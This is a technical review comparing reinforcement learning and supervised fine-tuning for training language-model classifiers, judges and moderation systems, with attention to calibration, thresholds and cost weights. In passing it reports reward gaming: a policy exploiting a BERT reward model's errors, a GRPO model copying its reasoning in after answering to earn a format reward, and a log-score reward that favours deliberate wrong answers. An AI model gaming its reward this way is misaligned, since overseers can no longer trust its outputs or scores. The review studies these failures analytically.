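Part of the gap between PPO and SFT may arise because Somayajula and colleagues drew one answer at random from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.8, a random draw is right 80 per cent of the time, while the most probable label is right every time. Expected reward is the accuracy of such random draws, so PPO directly optimised what the test measured. The cross-entropy loss used in SFT gives no incentive to raise the probability past the level that the labels support. The team also tuned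 the batch size for PPO on each task but used one fixed size for SFT.

GRPO did about as well as PPO. On the four tasks other than SST-2 for which the team ran all three methods, GRPO averaged 82.0, PPO 81.7 and SFT 77.6. A training step took 25 per cent longer with GRPO than with SFT, and 4 per cent longer with PPO than with SFT.

Somayajula and colleagues also applied full RLHF to SST-2, with a learned reward model. For each of 5,000 sentences, Llama generated four answers, each with a verdict and a short analysis. GPT-4o ranked the answers, placing correct verdicts above wrong ones. The researchers trained a 110-million-parameter BERT model on these rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss, then used PPO to maximise the scores it gave. Accuracy fell from 96.4 to 89.7 per cent.

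This result fits the theory, because the small BERT model had to solve the sentiment task itself to score a verdict, and the policy learned its errors. The team suspects that the result was caused by the small sample and by the policy exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. The written analyses did improve, from 3.5 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, but GPT-4o provided both these scores and the original rankings.

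### BinaryPPO's very large gains

*BinaryPPO* (Pandey and Jin, 2026) reports gains of 40 to 60 points over SFT. Pandey and Jin trained Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B on eight two-label tasks, including causal-reasoning questions (CLadder), film reviews (IMDB), moderation decisions, and prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safeguards (JailbreakBench).

The model chooses a label a for input x without reasoning, and its reward depends on how probable that label was:

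r = κ · s · log π_old(a | x)

Here π_old is the policy before the update, s is positive for a correct label and negative for a wrong one, and κ is a scaling constant. A value network supplies the baseline, and PPO's clipped objective uses the resulting advantage. The loss also includes a squared error that trains the value network, a supervised term on the true label, and an entropy bonus that favours spread-out probabilities.

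| Accuracy (%), Qwen2.5 3B | Untrained | SFT, 20 epochs | PPO | BinaryPPO | Without entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 49.87 | 49.75 | 50.00 | 94.97 | 49.87 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 46.15 | 48.76 | 37.71 | 97.35 | 12.46 |
| IMDB | 54.97 | 55.38 | 51.14 | 98.26 | 7.74 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 37.98 | 42.80 | 97.50 | 98.39 | 23.33 |
| JailbreakBench | 50.50 | 47.50 | 84.50 | 98.00 | 55.00 |

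The SFT results are the first reason to doubt the reported gains. After twenty passes through 25,000 film reviews, Qwen scored 55.4 per cent, hardly better than before training. Somayajula and colleagues' SFT model reached 96 per cent on a similar task. On all eight tasks, both models finished SFT within about six points of their starting scores. The reported gains are therefore mostly the difference between a working classifier and a baseline that learned almost nothing.

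Maximising the printed reward would also teach the model to choose wrong labels. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so with κ = 1 a correct label at probability 0.9 earns −0.11 and a wrong label at 0.1 earns +2.30. A negative κ would make correct labels earn more than wrong ones, but a correct label would then earn 2.30 at a probability of 0.1 and only 0.11 at 0.9, so the reward would fall as the model became more confident in the correct label.

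The printed loss also has sign problems. Training minimises it, but PPO's objective, which should be maximised, appears in it with a plus sign. With a positive κ, the two reversals cancel and the update favours correct labels, but the clip no longer stops the update from going too far. The supervised term also has the wrong sign, so minimising it would lower the true label's probability. The actual code must differ from at least one of these formulas.

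If the supervised term works as intended, BinaryPPO includes ordinary cross-entropy training. None of the published ablations removes this term. One ablation drops the BinaryPPO objective but keeps balanced sampling of the two labels, and still averages 82 per cent with Qwen and 91 per cent with Gemma. The unusual reward can therefore explain only part of the gap between SFT and BinaryPPO.

The 7.74 per cent accuracy in the last column of the table is too low to be the collapse that Pandey and Jin say the entropy bonus prevents. A two-label classifier that collapses onto one label scores about 50 per cent on a balanced dataset such as IMDB. One that scores 7.74 per cent must have learned to distinguish the labels but give the wrong one, and reversing its answers would make it 92.26 per cent accurate. An entropy bonus treats both labels alike, so it cannot turn wrong answers into right ones.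 A reversed sign in the comparison run would explain the result, as would a large share of outputs that matched neither label, if the scoring counted them as errors.

The near-perfect accuracies were probably measured partly on training examples. The study uses 200 JailbreakBench prompts, and every score on them is a multiple of 0.5 per cent, as expected if all 200 were scored. A test set of 40 prompts would give multiples of 2.5, so it could not produce scores such as 60.5 or 84.5. The OpenAI Moderation results are also consistent with scoring all 1,680 examples. If the models were trained on some of these examples, the scores reflect memorisation as well as generalisation. That would make the SFT result even stranger, because a language model should be able to memorise most of 200 short prompts in 20 passes.

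Accuracy drops sharply on data from other sources. Pandey and Jin rebuilt about 17,000 CLadder questions with code from one of the dataset's creators. On these, Qwen scored 50.00 per cent and Gemma 87.46, so at least Gemma had learned something that transferred. Models trained on one of the two safety datasets and tested on the other scored between 53.5 and 62.3 per cent. The lowest of these scores, on 200 prompts, has a standard error of 3.5 points, so it is consistent with guessing. To test BinaryPPO fairly, researchers would need to train the same model with cross-entropy alone, using the same balanced sampling, and score both versions on unseen examples.

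### Whether written reasoning helps

Unlike a classifier trained by SFT, a reasoning classifier learns from rewards and writes before it answers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these two differences in *To Think or Not To Think*. They trained Qwen2-VL 2B, a model that reads images and text, on 11 image datasets with only four labelled images per class. The prompt listed up to 100 possible labels. One GRPO version reasoned before naming a label, while the other was rewarded only if its entire output matched the label, which left no room for reasoning.

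| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | SFT | GRPO with reasoning | GRPO without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 datasets | 62.2 | 70.7 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| ImageNet | 70.8 | 41.6 | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 35.8 | 71.1 | 80.2 | 92.5 |
| Flowers102 | 64.4 | 96.9 | 86.6 | 91.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 45.7 | 75.2 | 49.5 | 58.0 |

The version without reasoning was better on nine datasets, equal on one and worse on one. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on four datasets, with a smaller gap of 4.6 points. During training with reasoning, the responses sometimes became abruptly shorter just as accuracy rose, which may mean that the reasoning text was unnecessary.

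Li and colleagues suspected that reasoning before the answer slows learning, so they asked the larger model to answer first and explain afterwards. This raised its average from 77.3 to 80.9 per cent, still below the 81.9 per cent it scored without any explanation. Reasoning helped the larger model on mathematical problems with images, where it scored 64.6 per cent with reasoning and 59.1 per cent without. The smaller model did worse with reasoning even on these problems, and much of its reasoning contributed nothing to the answer.

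It is harder to explain why GRPO without reasoning beat SFT, because a model that doesn't reason is close to a direct classifier, and in theory cross-entropy should have the advantage there. Part of GRPO's lead comes from SFT's failure on two datasets. SFT ended 29 points below the untrained model on ImageNet and 22 below on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, which Li and colleagues attribute to the long lists of labels in those prompts. Without these two datasets, GRPO's lead shrinks from 13.7 points to 6.1.

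The remaining lead may reflect the tiny training sets. A model trained with cross-entropy can memorise four images per class, whereas GRPO strengthens answers the model already gives, and its KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. These limits would hurt GRPO where the model knows little, which may explain why SFT won by 17 points on EuroSAT. Low starting accuracy can't be the only cause, though, since the model began even lower on Stanford Cars and GRPO did very well there.

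Training on ImageNet took 35 minutes with SFT, 94 minutes with GRPO without reasoning, and 1,587 minutes with GRPO and reasoning. For this kind of task, reasoning made GRPO training take 17 times as long and slightly lowered accuracy.

### New labels and new kinds of input

A moderation team would like to add a rule category by changing the prompt, without retraining the model. Jungo and Fischer (2025) tested a similar change in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision model to sort scanned documents into types such as letter, invoice and memo. The GRPO training used eight rollouts per document and rewarded the model for choosing the right type and for giving its reasoning before the answer.

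With 1,600 training images covering all 16 types, SFT scored 85.6 per cent on similar scans and GRPO 77.5. All the overall scores are multiples of 1/160, which suggests a test set of only 160 images, of which SFT got 137 right and GRPO 124. On 1,002 newer documents, GRPO led by 96.2 per cent to 94.2, or about 20 documents. Both models did better on these than on the old scans, so this change of data made the task easier.

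The more telling experiment withheld six of the 16 types from training.

| Documents shown | Types listed in the prompt | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trained types | those 10 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| 6 new types | those 6 | 43.2 | 78.7 | 48.4 |
| 6 new types | all 16 | 18.2 | 58.3 | 33.9 |
| 10 trained types | only the 6 new types | 76.8 | 9.8 | 54.5 |

In the last row, a model that follows the prompt would score zero, because the true type isn't on the list. The SFT model still named the true type three times in four, because it had learned to answer with one of ten words whatever the prompt asked. Applying GRPO after SFT only partly corrected this, which matters in practice because teams often run the two stages in that order.

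The gap on new types is far too large to be due to chance, even with a small test set. But it doesn't prove that GRPO taught the model a general skill, because Jungo and Fischer give no score for the untrained model, which may have recognised the six types as well as the model trained with GRPO. If so, GRPO preserved an ability that SFT damaged, much as it preserved the recognition of clothes in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with digits.

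Somayajula and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked models trained on SST-2 film reviews to rate Amazon product reviews from 1 to 5. Before this training, the model was right 27 per cent of the time. The PPO model was right 39 per cent of the time. The SFT model scored under 1 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from random ratings, because it often failed to produce a rating in the required form. SFT also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 6.94 to 7.38, while PPO raised it to 6.97.

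SFT doesn't always damage a model in this way. When Li and colleagues withheld half of the classes in each of their 11 datasets, SFT raised average accuracy on the withheld classes from 66.3 to 70.7 per cent, and GRPO without reasoning raised it to 81.9. On Flowers102, however, SFT scored 95.0 per cent on flowers it had not seen in training, compared with 76.7 for GRPO without reasoning.

SFT scored higher than GRPO when models were trained on images and tested on text, or the reverse. Jungo and Fischer took models trained on document images and tested them on only the words that text-recognition software had extracted. SFT scored 60.6 per cent and GRPO 52.5. When models trained on text were tested on images, SFT scored 43.8 per cent and GRPO 25.0. Format errors account for part of GRPO's low score on images, but they were rare in the test on text.

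Jungo and Fischer also struggled to keep GRPO training stable. In the run with all 16 types, the model began to answer before it reasoned and sometimes copied the reasoning in afterwards, which earned the format reward. This may explain why GRPO trailed SFT with all 16 types but matched it with ten, where the problem did not occur.

The ten-type GRPO model's accuracy fell from 90.2 to 75.9 per cent when it was forced to skip its reasoning at test time. This test differs from Li and colleagues', which may explain the apparent contradiction between the results. The model here had always reasoned during training, and without that step about a third of its outputs no longer had the required form. The model trained with SFT and then GRPO lost no accuracy when it skipped the reasoning.

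### Judges that choose the better of two answers

A reward model is a two-label classifier of answer pairs, and developers now train some reward models by reinforcement learning too. Such a model reads a prompt and two answers, reasons about them and names the better one. The recorded preference is the correct label, so a program can compute the reward. *IRPM* (2026) describes two earlier models, RM-R1 and RRM, this way.

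In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers. For 17,000 chat prompts, the worse answer was a model's response to a distorted version of the prompt, and for 5,000 maths problems it was one with the wrong result. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the team trained on each pair in both orders and added a reward that the judge earns only if it is right both times.

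An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, learned from the same pairs through two rounds of DPO.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | DPO | J1 (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, preferences and checkable answers | 55.5 | 54.1 | 59.8 |
| 8B, hard pairs, right in both orders | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| 70B, preferences and checkable answers | 65.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| 70B, hard pairs, right in both orders | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |

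The small DPO judge was worse than the untrained model on both tests, and J1's lead over DPO was wider at that size than at 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench, an easier test, the large DPO judge scored half a point higher than J1. Since both methods train written reasoning, the comparison provides little evidence about whether a judge should reason at all.

The Bradley-Terry loss is the better comparison for that question, because it trains a plain scorer that does no reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues list two DeepSeek models with 27 billion parameters, each trained on 237,000 preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry model scored 67.5 per cent on the test in the table's first and third rows. The judge trained by reinforcement learning used much more computation per answer and scored 62.2 per cent, or 65.2 after combining 32 judgments, even though it had first gone through supervised training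 on 1.27 million examples.

J1's 70-billion-parameter judge beat that scorer overall, but it was also far larger. Comparing the judge with the same model before training shows more clearly where the training helped. Accuracy rose from 65.9 to 66.3 per cent on pairs from real chats, where people had recorded their preferences, and from 73.1 to 86.0 per cent on pairs of solutions to maths problems. Maths made up almost a quarter of the training data, which may have added to the difference, but the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps when the answer has to be worked out.

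Papers from 2026 disagree about which kind of model to prefer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models can't reason and so learn surface features that correlate with the preferred answers. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that a judge that writes its verdict in words usually gives a yes or no or a coarse rating, while a plain scorer gives a continuous score. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the two kinds of model.

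Comparing answers in pairs also takes more judgments than scoring them one at a time. Ranking 16 answers to one prompt takes 120 judgments if every pair is compared, but 16 if each answer is scored separately. Scoring answers separately also removes any effect of their order, which is why Whitehouse and colleagues trained another version of J1 that gives a single answer a score from 0 to 10. The training data held only pairs, so the model scored both answers separately and received a reward of 1 if the better one got the higher score. *IRPM* extends this method by sampling a group of judgments for each answer and comparing the two groups.

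### What separates wins from losses

The quality of the SFT baseline explains more of these results than any other factor. Reinforcement learning's largest gains came on SST-2, ImageNet, SUN397 and nearly all of BinaryPPO's tasks, and on each of these SFT scored close to the untrained model or below it. GRPO did worse than SFT where SFT worked well, as in all 12 of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons. A team can easily check for a weak SFT baseline by comparing its SFT model with the untrained one and with a small classifier such as BERT.

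The number of labels matters less than it did for image networks trained from scratch. GRPO trailed SFT by 1 to 8 points on the 18 voice-assistant categories and by 8 to 19 on the six emotions. A pretrained model can give the right label a high probability however long the list is. Training suffers when the model gives the right label such a low probability that often no rollout contains it. If that probability is 5 per cent, at least one answer is correct in 19 per cent of groups of four rollouts and 56 per cent of groups of 16.

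Reasoning was worthwhile on maths but did little for recognising objects or predicting which chat reply people prefer. Moderation probably involves both kinds of task. Spotting a slur resembles recognising an object, while applying a long rule with exceptions is more like solving a maths problem. None of these experiments tested models on applying a long written policy.

The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when the list of labels changes, and its advantage there may come largely from preserving the model's earlier abilities. This matters most to a platform that often changes its rules. If the categories are stable and labelled examples are plentiful, Zeng and colleagues' results favour SFT. However, all the direct comparisons with SFT used models of at most 11 billion parameters, and a stronger model would start with more abilities to preserve and better reasoning to reward.

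## Measurements of probabilities, thresholds and unequal error costs

The language-model experiments mostly counted correct labels. A moderation platform also needs the probability that each post is a violation, because it sets its threshold on that probability. A reward for correct labels does not train a model to report this probability accurately.

### What a correctness reward does to a probability

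Suppose reviewers marked 70 per cent of a certain kind of post as violating, and nothing in the text separates those posts from the other 30 per cent. A direct classifier must then give them all the same probability p of "violating". If a correct label earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

The expected reward rises with p, reaching 0.70 at p = 1. At the accurate probability, p = 0.7, it is only 0.58. Training on this reward pushes the classifier towards certainty on posts where it will be wrong three times in ten.

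Proper scoring rules avoid this because their expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Its expected value here is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest at p = 0.7. Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, so the optimum of ordinary supervised training is 0.7 too, while DPO's optimum is usually overconfident.

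GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't help. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, the division changes the objective on a labelled post from the true label's probability to twice the arcsine of that probability's square root. Averaged over the 70 per cent and the 30 per cent, this objective also rises until p = 1.

MaxRL, which approximates likelihood, should do better. With T = 16, the best p for these posts under its weights is almost exactly 0.70. It still loses rare outcomes, because its optimum is again complete certainty when fewer than one in T + 1 similar posts (about 6 per cent for T = 16) has the minority label.

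A KL penalty keeps p below 1, but the optimal value of p depends on β and the reference model as well as on the data. "Violating" earns 0.4 more than "allowed" on average, so the optimal odds of "violating" are the reference odds multiplied by e^(0.4/β). If the reference model gives both labels equal probability, p is 0.70 only if β is about 0.472.

| Share marked violating | β = 0.472, even reference | β = 0.472, reference already correct | β = 0.04, even reference |
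|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.993 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99995 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.98 | above 0.999999 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0.999 | above 0.999999 |

The β that suits one kind of post is wrong for the others. If the reference model is already calibrated, training makes the policy overconfident at any finite β.

### Rewarding a written probability

The obvious fix is to use a proper scoring rule as the reward. For a direct classifier, this amounts to ordinary training on cross-entropy or the Brier score. A reasoning classifier can write its reasoning and then a probability such as 0.7, which the trainer scores against the recorded label.

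Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested whether the usual algorithms learn accurate probabilities from such a reward. Their first task was artificial, with 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes". A minimal model took the category as input and output a probability of "yes" from 0.01 to 0.99. Its reward was the log of the probability it had given to the observed answer. In the second task, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, predicted whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell's pattern of gene activity, and laboratory results determined its reward.

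The comparison covered GRPO, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, PPO, and RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other rollouts in the group as each rollout's baseline. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, measured in ten bins. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

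| | ECE: artificial | ECE: gene data | AUROC: artificial | AUROC: gene data | Accuracy: artificial | Accuracy: gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On the artificial task, GRPO ended up assigning a probability of 0.99 to every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 to every category below it. The ECE matches the 0.24 expected from this behaviour, since the more common answer is right 75 per cent of the time on average when rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The failure does not affect accuracy, because the extreme probabilities are still on the correct side of 0.5.

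The gene result may overstate the damage a careful team would see, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated a late checkpoint to find out where the model was heading. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall early in training, and stopping early would have limited the damage. PPO's clipping had no noticeable effect on calibration, even with very tight limits.

The division causes overconfidence because all rollouts in a group share one observed outcome. Suppose the true rate is 0.7, and half the rollouts predict 0.6 while half predict 0.8. If the outcome is positive, 0.8 scores higher by log(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. If it is negative, 0.6 scores higher by log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the margins are 0.201 and 0.208, so the two predictions score almost equally on average, as they should.

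Dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage in this example into +1 or −1. Writing 0.8 then earns +1 about 70 per cent of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of +0.4. The larger margin on negative outcomes had penalised overconfidence, and the division removes that margin, effectively leaving a correctness reward.

More generally, if the written numbers cluster around a value m, the scores vary m/(1 − m) times as much on negative outcomes as on positive ones. The division therefore has the same effect as multiplying the true odds of a positive outcome by m/(1 − m). If m and the true probability are both 0.7, the model is trained towards 0.84. The target rises as the written numbers rise, so they keep moving towards 1. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias with a Brier reward and suspected that it affects proper scoring rules generally. The ratio m/(1 − m) is the same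 for every smooth proper scoring rule, provided the written numbers are close together.

With more than two outcomes, the error can take other forms. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that in large groups the division replaces the true probability q(k) of outcome k with a target proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

where σ(k) is the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores when k occurs and ε is a small constant. The target is correct only if every σ(k) is the same. When likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, the forecast becomes too sharp, but other patterns can flatten it or shift probability to the wrong outcome. For example, suppose the true probabilities of spam, harassment and threat are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spreads are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so harassment replaces spam as the most probable label. The proof covers a single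 update with the evidence held fixed, and the target moves as the policy changes.

Ye and colleagues also measured the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search dated news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They scored its forecasts with a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so the worst possible score is 2. Before this training, the model scored 0.731.

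| Reward | Brier score with division | Without division | Unusable forecasts with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

The gap in the first row is partly due to formatting, because each unusable forecast received the worst possible score. Excluding those forecasts roughly halves the gap. The second row is less affected by this problem, and there the division left the model with worse probabilities than it had before training. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either comparison. The forecasts in these runs became too sharp, as in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

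### Combining correctness with confidence

When there are too many possible answers to list a probability for each, the model can give one answer and its confidence in that answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score this with

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the written confidence. If the answer has a chance a of being right, the best q is a, and the expected reward is then a². The model therefore does best by choosing the likeliest answer and reporting its true chance.

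Replacing the Brier term with a log score can reward deliberate mistakes. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Choosing the most likely label and reporting 0.50 gives an average reward of −0.19, while choosing the least likely and reporting 0.01 gives −0.05. The near-certain error gets a higher reward because its outcome is easier to predict. This can't happen with two labels, because their probabilities are a and 1 − a. Both choices are then equally easy to predict, so the correctness term favours the more likely one.

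Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. They also tested the models on six other datasets. Following earlier work on forecasting, they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy (%) | ECE |
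|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The large fall in ECE, from 0.37 to 0.03, is relative to a model trained on correctness alone, which had not been trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline is the separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained with cross-entropy to predict whether each answer was right. It came close to the combined reward on HotpotQA. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, both methods had an ECE of 0.10, and the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The combined reward's clearest advantage is that it needs only one model, but its calibration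 on unfamiliar datasets was still poor.

Prompting the model to reflect on its uncertainty improved calibration much less than adding a Brier term to the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis.

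A two-label moderation classifier can use a simpler reward. The model can write the probability of "violating" and be rewarded only on that number, using a proper scoring rule. The platform then applies its threshold to the number to assign a label.

### Why a label's probability saturates after reasoning

Instead of asking for a written number, a platform might read the probability that the model gives to the word "violating" when it comes to name a label. For a direct classifier this works well. For a reasoning classifier, the probability that matters is an average over everything the model might have written first:

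P(violating | post) = Σ P(reasoning | post) · P(violating | post, reasoning)

A single rollout gives only one value of the last factor. If its reasoning concludes that the post breaks the harassment rule, the next label is almost certain to be "violating". The probability then measures whether the label agrees with the reasoning and gives little information about whether the reasoning is right.

Suppose 70 per cent of rollouts classify a post as a violation, and each assigns a probability of 0.99 to its conclusion. A single rollout then gives a violation score of 0.99 or 0.01, while the average over many rollouts is about 0.70. Averaging 16 rollouts gives a standard error of about 0.11 and takes 16 times as much compute as a single rollout. Averaging helps only while rollouts reach different conclusions, and training with a correctness reward makes their conclusions more alike.

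Damani and colleagues took the average probability of the answer's tokens as the model's confidence and got an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. These scores were inflated but still ranked answers usefully, with an AUROC of 0.72, the best of any method on that dataset. On mathematics the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. A platform can correct inflated scores by rescaling them, but rescaling won't make them better at ranking answers.

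### Recall when false alarms must be rare

The order of items matters most among those with the highest scores. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models that detect unsafe text and models that detect claims unsupported by a source document, both with and without reasoning before the label. Each item's score was the probability of the label's token. They measured recall with each threshold set to flag at most 1 per cent of harmless items.

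Reasoning raised overall accuracy, by up to 11.1 points for the fine-tuned models. But at the strict threshold, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned for safety found 40.0 per cent of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8 per cent with it. At the default threshold of 0.5, the same model with reasoning found 76.9 per cent of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 15.3 per cent of harmless ones.

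If these rates held on a platform where 200 of 10,000 posts break the rules, the three settings would give:

| | Violations caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, threshold 0.5 | 154 | 1,499 | 9% |
| With reasoning, 1% false alarms | 28 | 98 | 22% |
| Without reasoning, 1% false alarms | 80 | 98 | 45% |

To find the cause, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the label's probability. In one example, a harmless input's probability of being unsafe rose from 9 per cent to 99 per cent as the reasoning continued. Across false alarms, the average probability rose steadily towards 100 per cent. Scores clustered near 0 and 1, and Meta saw the same pattern in its moderation models. If more than 1 per cent of harmless posts score near 1, keeping the false-alarm rate below 1 per cent requires a threshold so high that it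 also excludes most violations.

The fine-tuned safety model was trained on written examples of reasoning, so this effect can arise without reinforcement learning. A correctness reward also favours certainty, so it would probably increase the effect.

Asking the models to write their confidence did not solve the problem. On nine safety datasets, QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, had these average recalls at 1 per cent false alarms:

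| Score used | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label's token | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Confidence written by the model | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Overall, written confidence ranked items much as the token probabilities did, but models tend to repeat a few round numbers. If 3 per cent of harmless posts score 95, no threshold can flag only 1 per cent of harmless posts. These models were not trained with a proper scoring rule, which might have given them a finer scale.

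Reasoning sometimes improves recall. On questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B detected 70.6 per cent of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6 per cent without, because its reasoning produced very few false alarms. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised recall to 79.2 per cent. Across the datasets for unsupported claims, this average usually matched or beat the better mode. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 per cent certain also helped, raising recall with reasoning on one dataset from 21.5 to 40.1 per cent. Direct classification still generally did better.

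### A separate classification head

Another way to avoid saturation is to take the probability before the reasoning begins. Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, add a small classifier, or head, to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and outputs a probability. The model then writes an explanation and a label in the usual way. Training adds the two losses together:

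total loss = cross-entropy on the label from the head + cross-entropy on the written explanation and label

Another language model wrote the explanations, with up to five attempts per example. Yoon and colleagues kept the first explanation that led to the recorded label and dropped the example if every attempt failed. They used no reinforcement learning. Training the head alone gave the model a classifier but destroyed its ability to write. By the thirteenth pass through the data, it produced strings of unrelated syllables.

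They tested the method on predicting deaths from hospital discharge notes and on judging whether a study's abstract supports a claim.

| AUROC | Written probability | Vote over 10 answers | Small network trained on labels | CLSGen head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.660 | 0.746 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.626 | 0.716 | 0.836 | 0.857 |
| Claim supported | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.853 | 0.946 |

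The written probabilities and votes came from a Llama model with no training on these tasks, so they are weak baselines. A small convolutional network trained from scratch predicted 30-day deaths as well as the head did. The results table doesn't include a language model with a head trained only on the labels, so it's unclear whether learning to explain improved the probabilities. Yoon and colleagues report AUROC, which measures ranking, but they give no calibration error.

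In this design, the reasoning also can't improve the score, because the head produces the score first. The explanation doesn't always match the score either. On both death tasks, Cohen's kappa between the head's labels and the written ones was about 0.61. Kappa is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no more than chance would predict. A moderator could therefore see a high violation score beside an explanation of why the post is allowed.

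A team can train the written part with reinforcement learning and still train the head with cross-entropy loss. GTA, the hybrid, already trains a supervised guess at the label before the reasoning, so the probability of that guess should be more useful for setting a threshold than the probability of the final answer.

### How GRPO cancels cost weights

Platforms rarely consider all errors equally bad. Weighting the reward by the true label is a simple way to reflect this, but it has almost no effect under GRPO. For example, a correct answer might earn 10 on a violating post and 1 on a harmless post.

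Suppose two of eight rollouts on a post are correct. If a correct answer earns w, the group's mean reward is 0.25w and its standard deviation is 0.433w. The advantages are

correct: (w − 0.25w) / 0.433w = 1.73

wrong: (0 − 0.25w) / 0.433w = −0.58

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so the weight w cancels and the model receives the same update whether the reward for a correct answer is 1 or 10. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the general case, in which a share ρ of a group's answers pass. Each passing answer gets an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and each other answer gets −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), so the advantages depend only on ρ. PPO and RLOO subtract a baseline without dividing by the group's spread, so the weights still affect the update.

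A team at Microsoft met this problem when training a model to decide whether to show adverts in a chatbot conversation. Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, regard an unwelcome advert as worse than a missed opportunity, and use these rewards:

| | Model shows an advert | Model shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Advert appropriate | 1 | −1 |
| Advert inappropriate | −2 | 1 |

The rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2 in the first row and by 3 in the second. Zuo and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference between the rows, and they only subtract the mean. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the correct and incorrect rollouts get advantages of 1.5 and −0.5 when an advert is appropriate, and 2.25 and −0.75 when it isn't.

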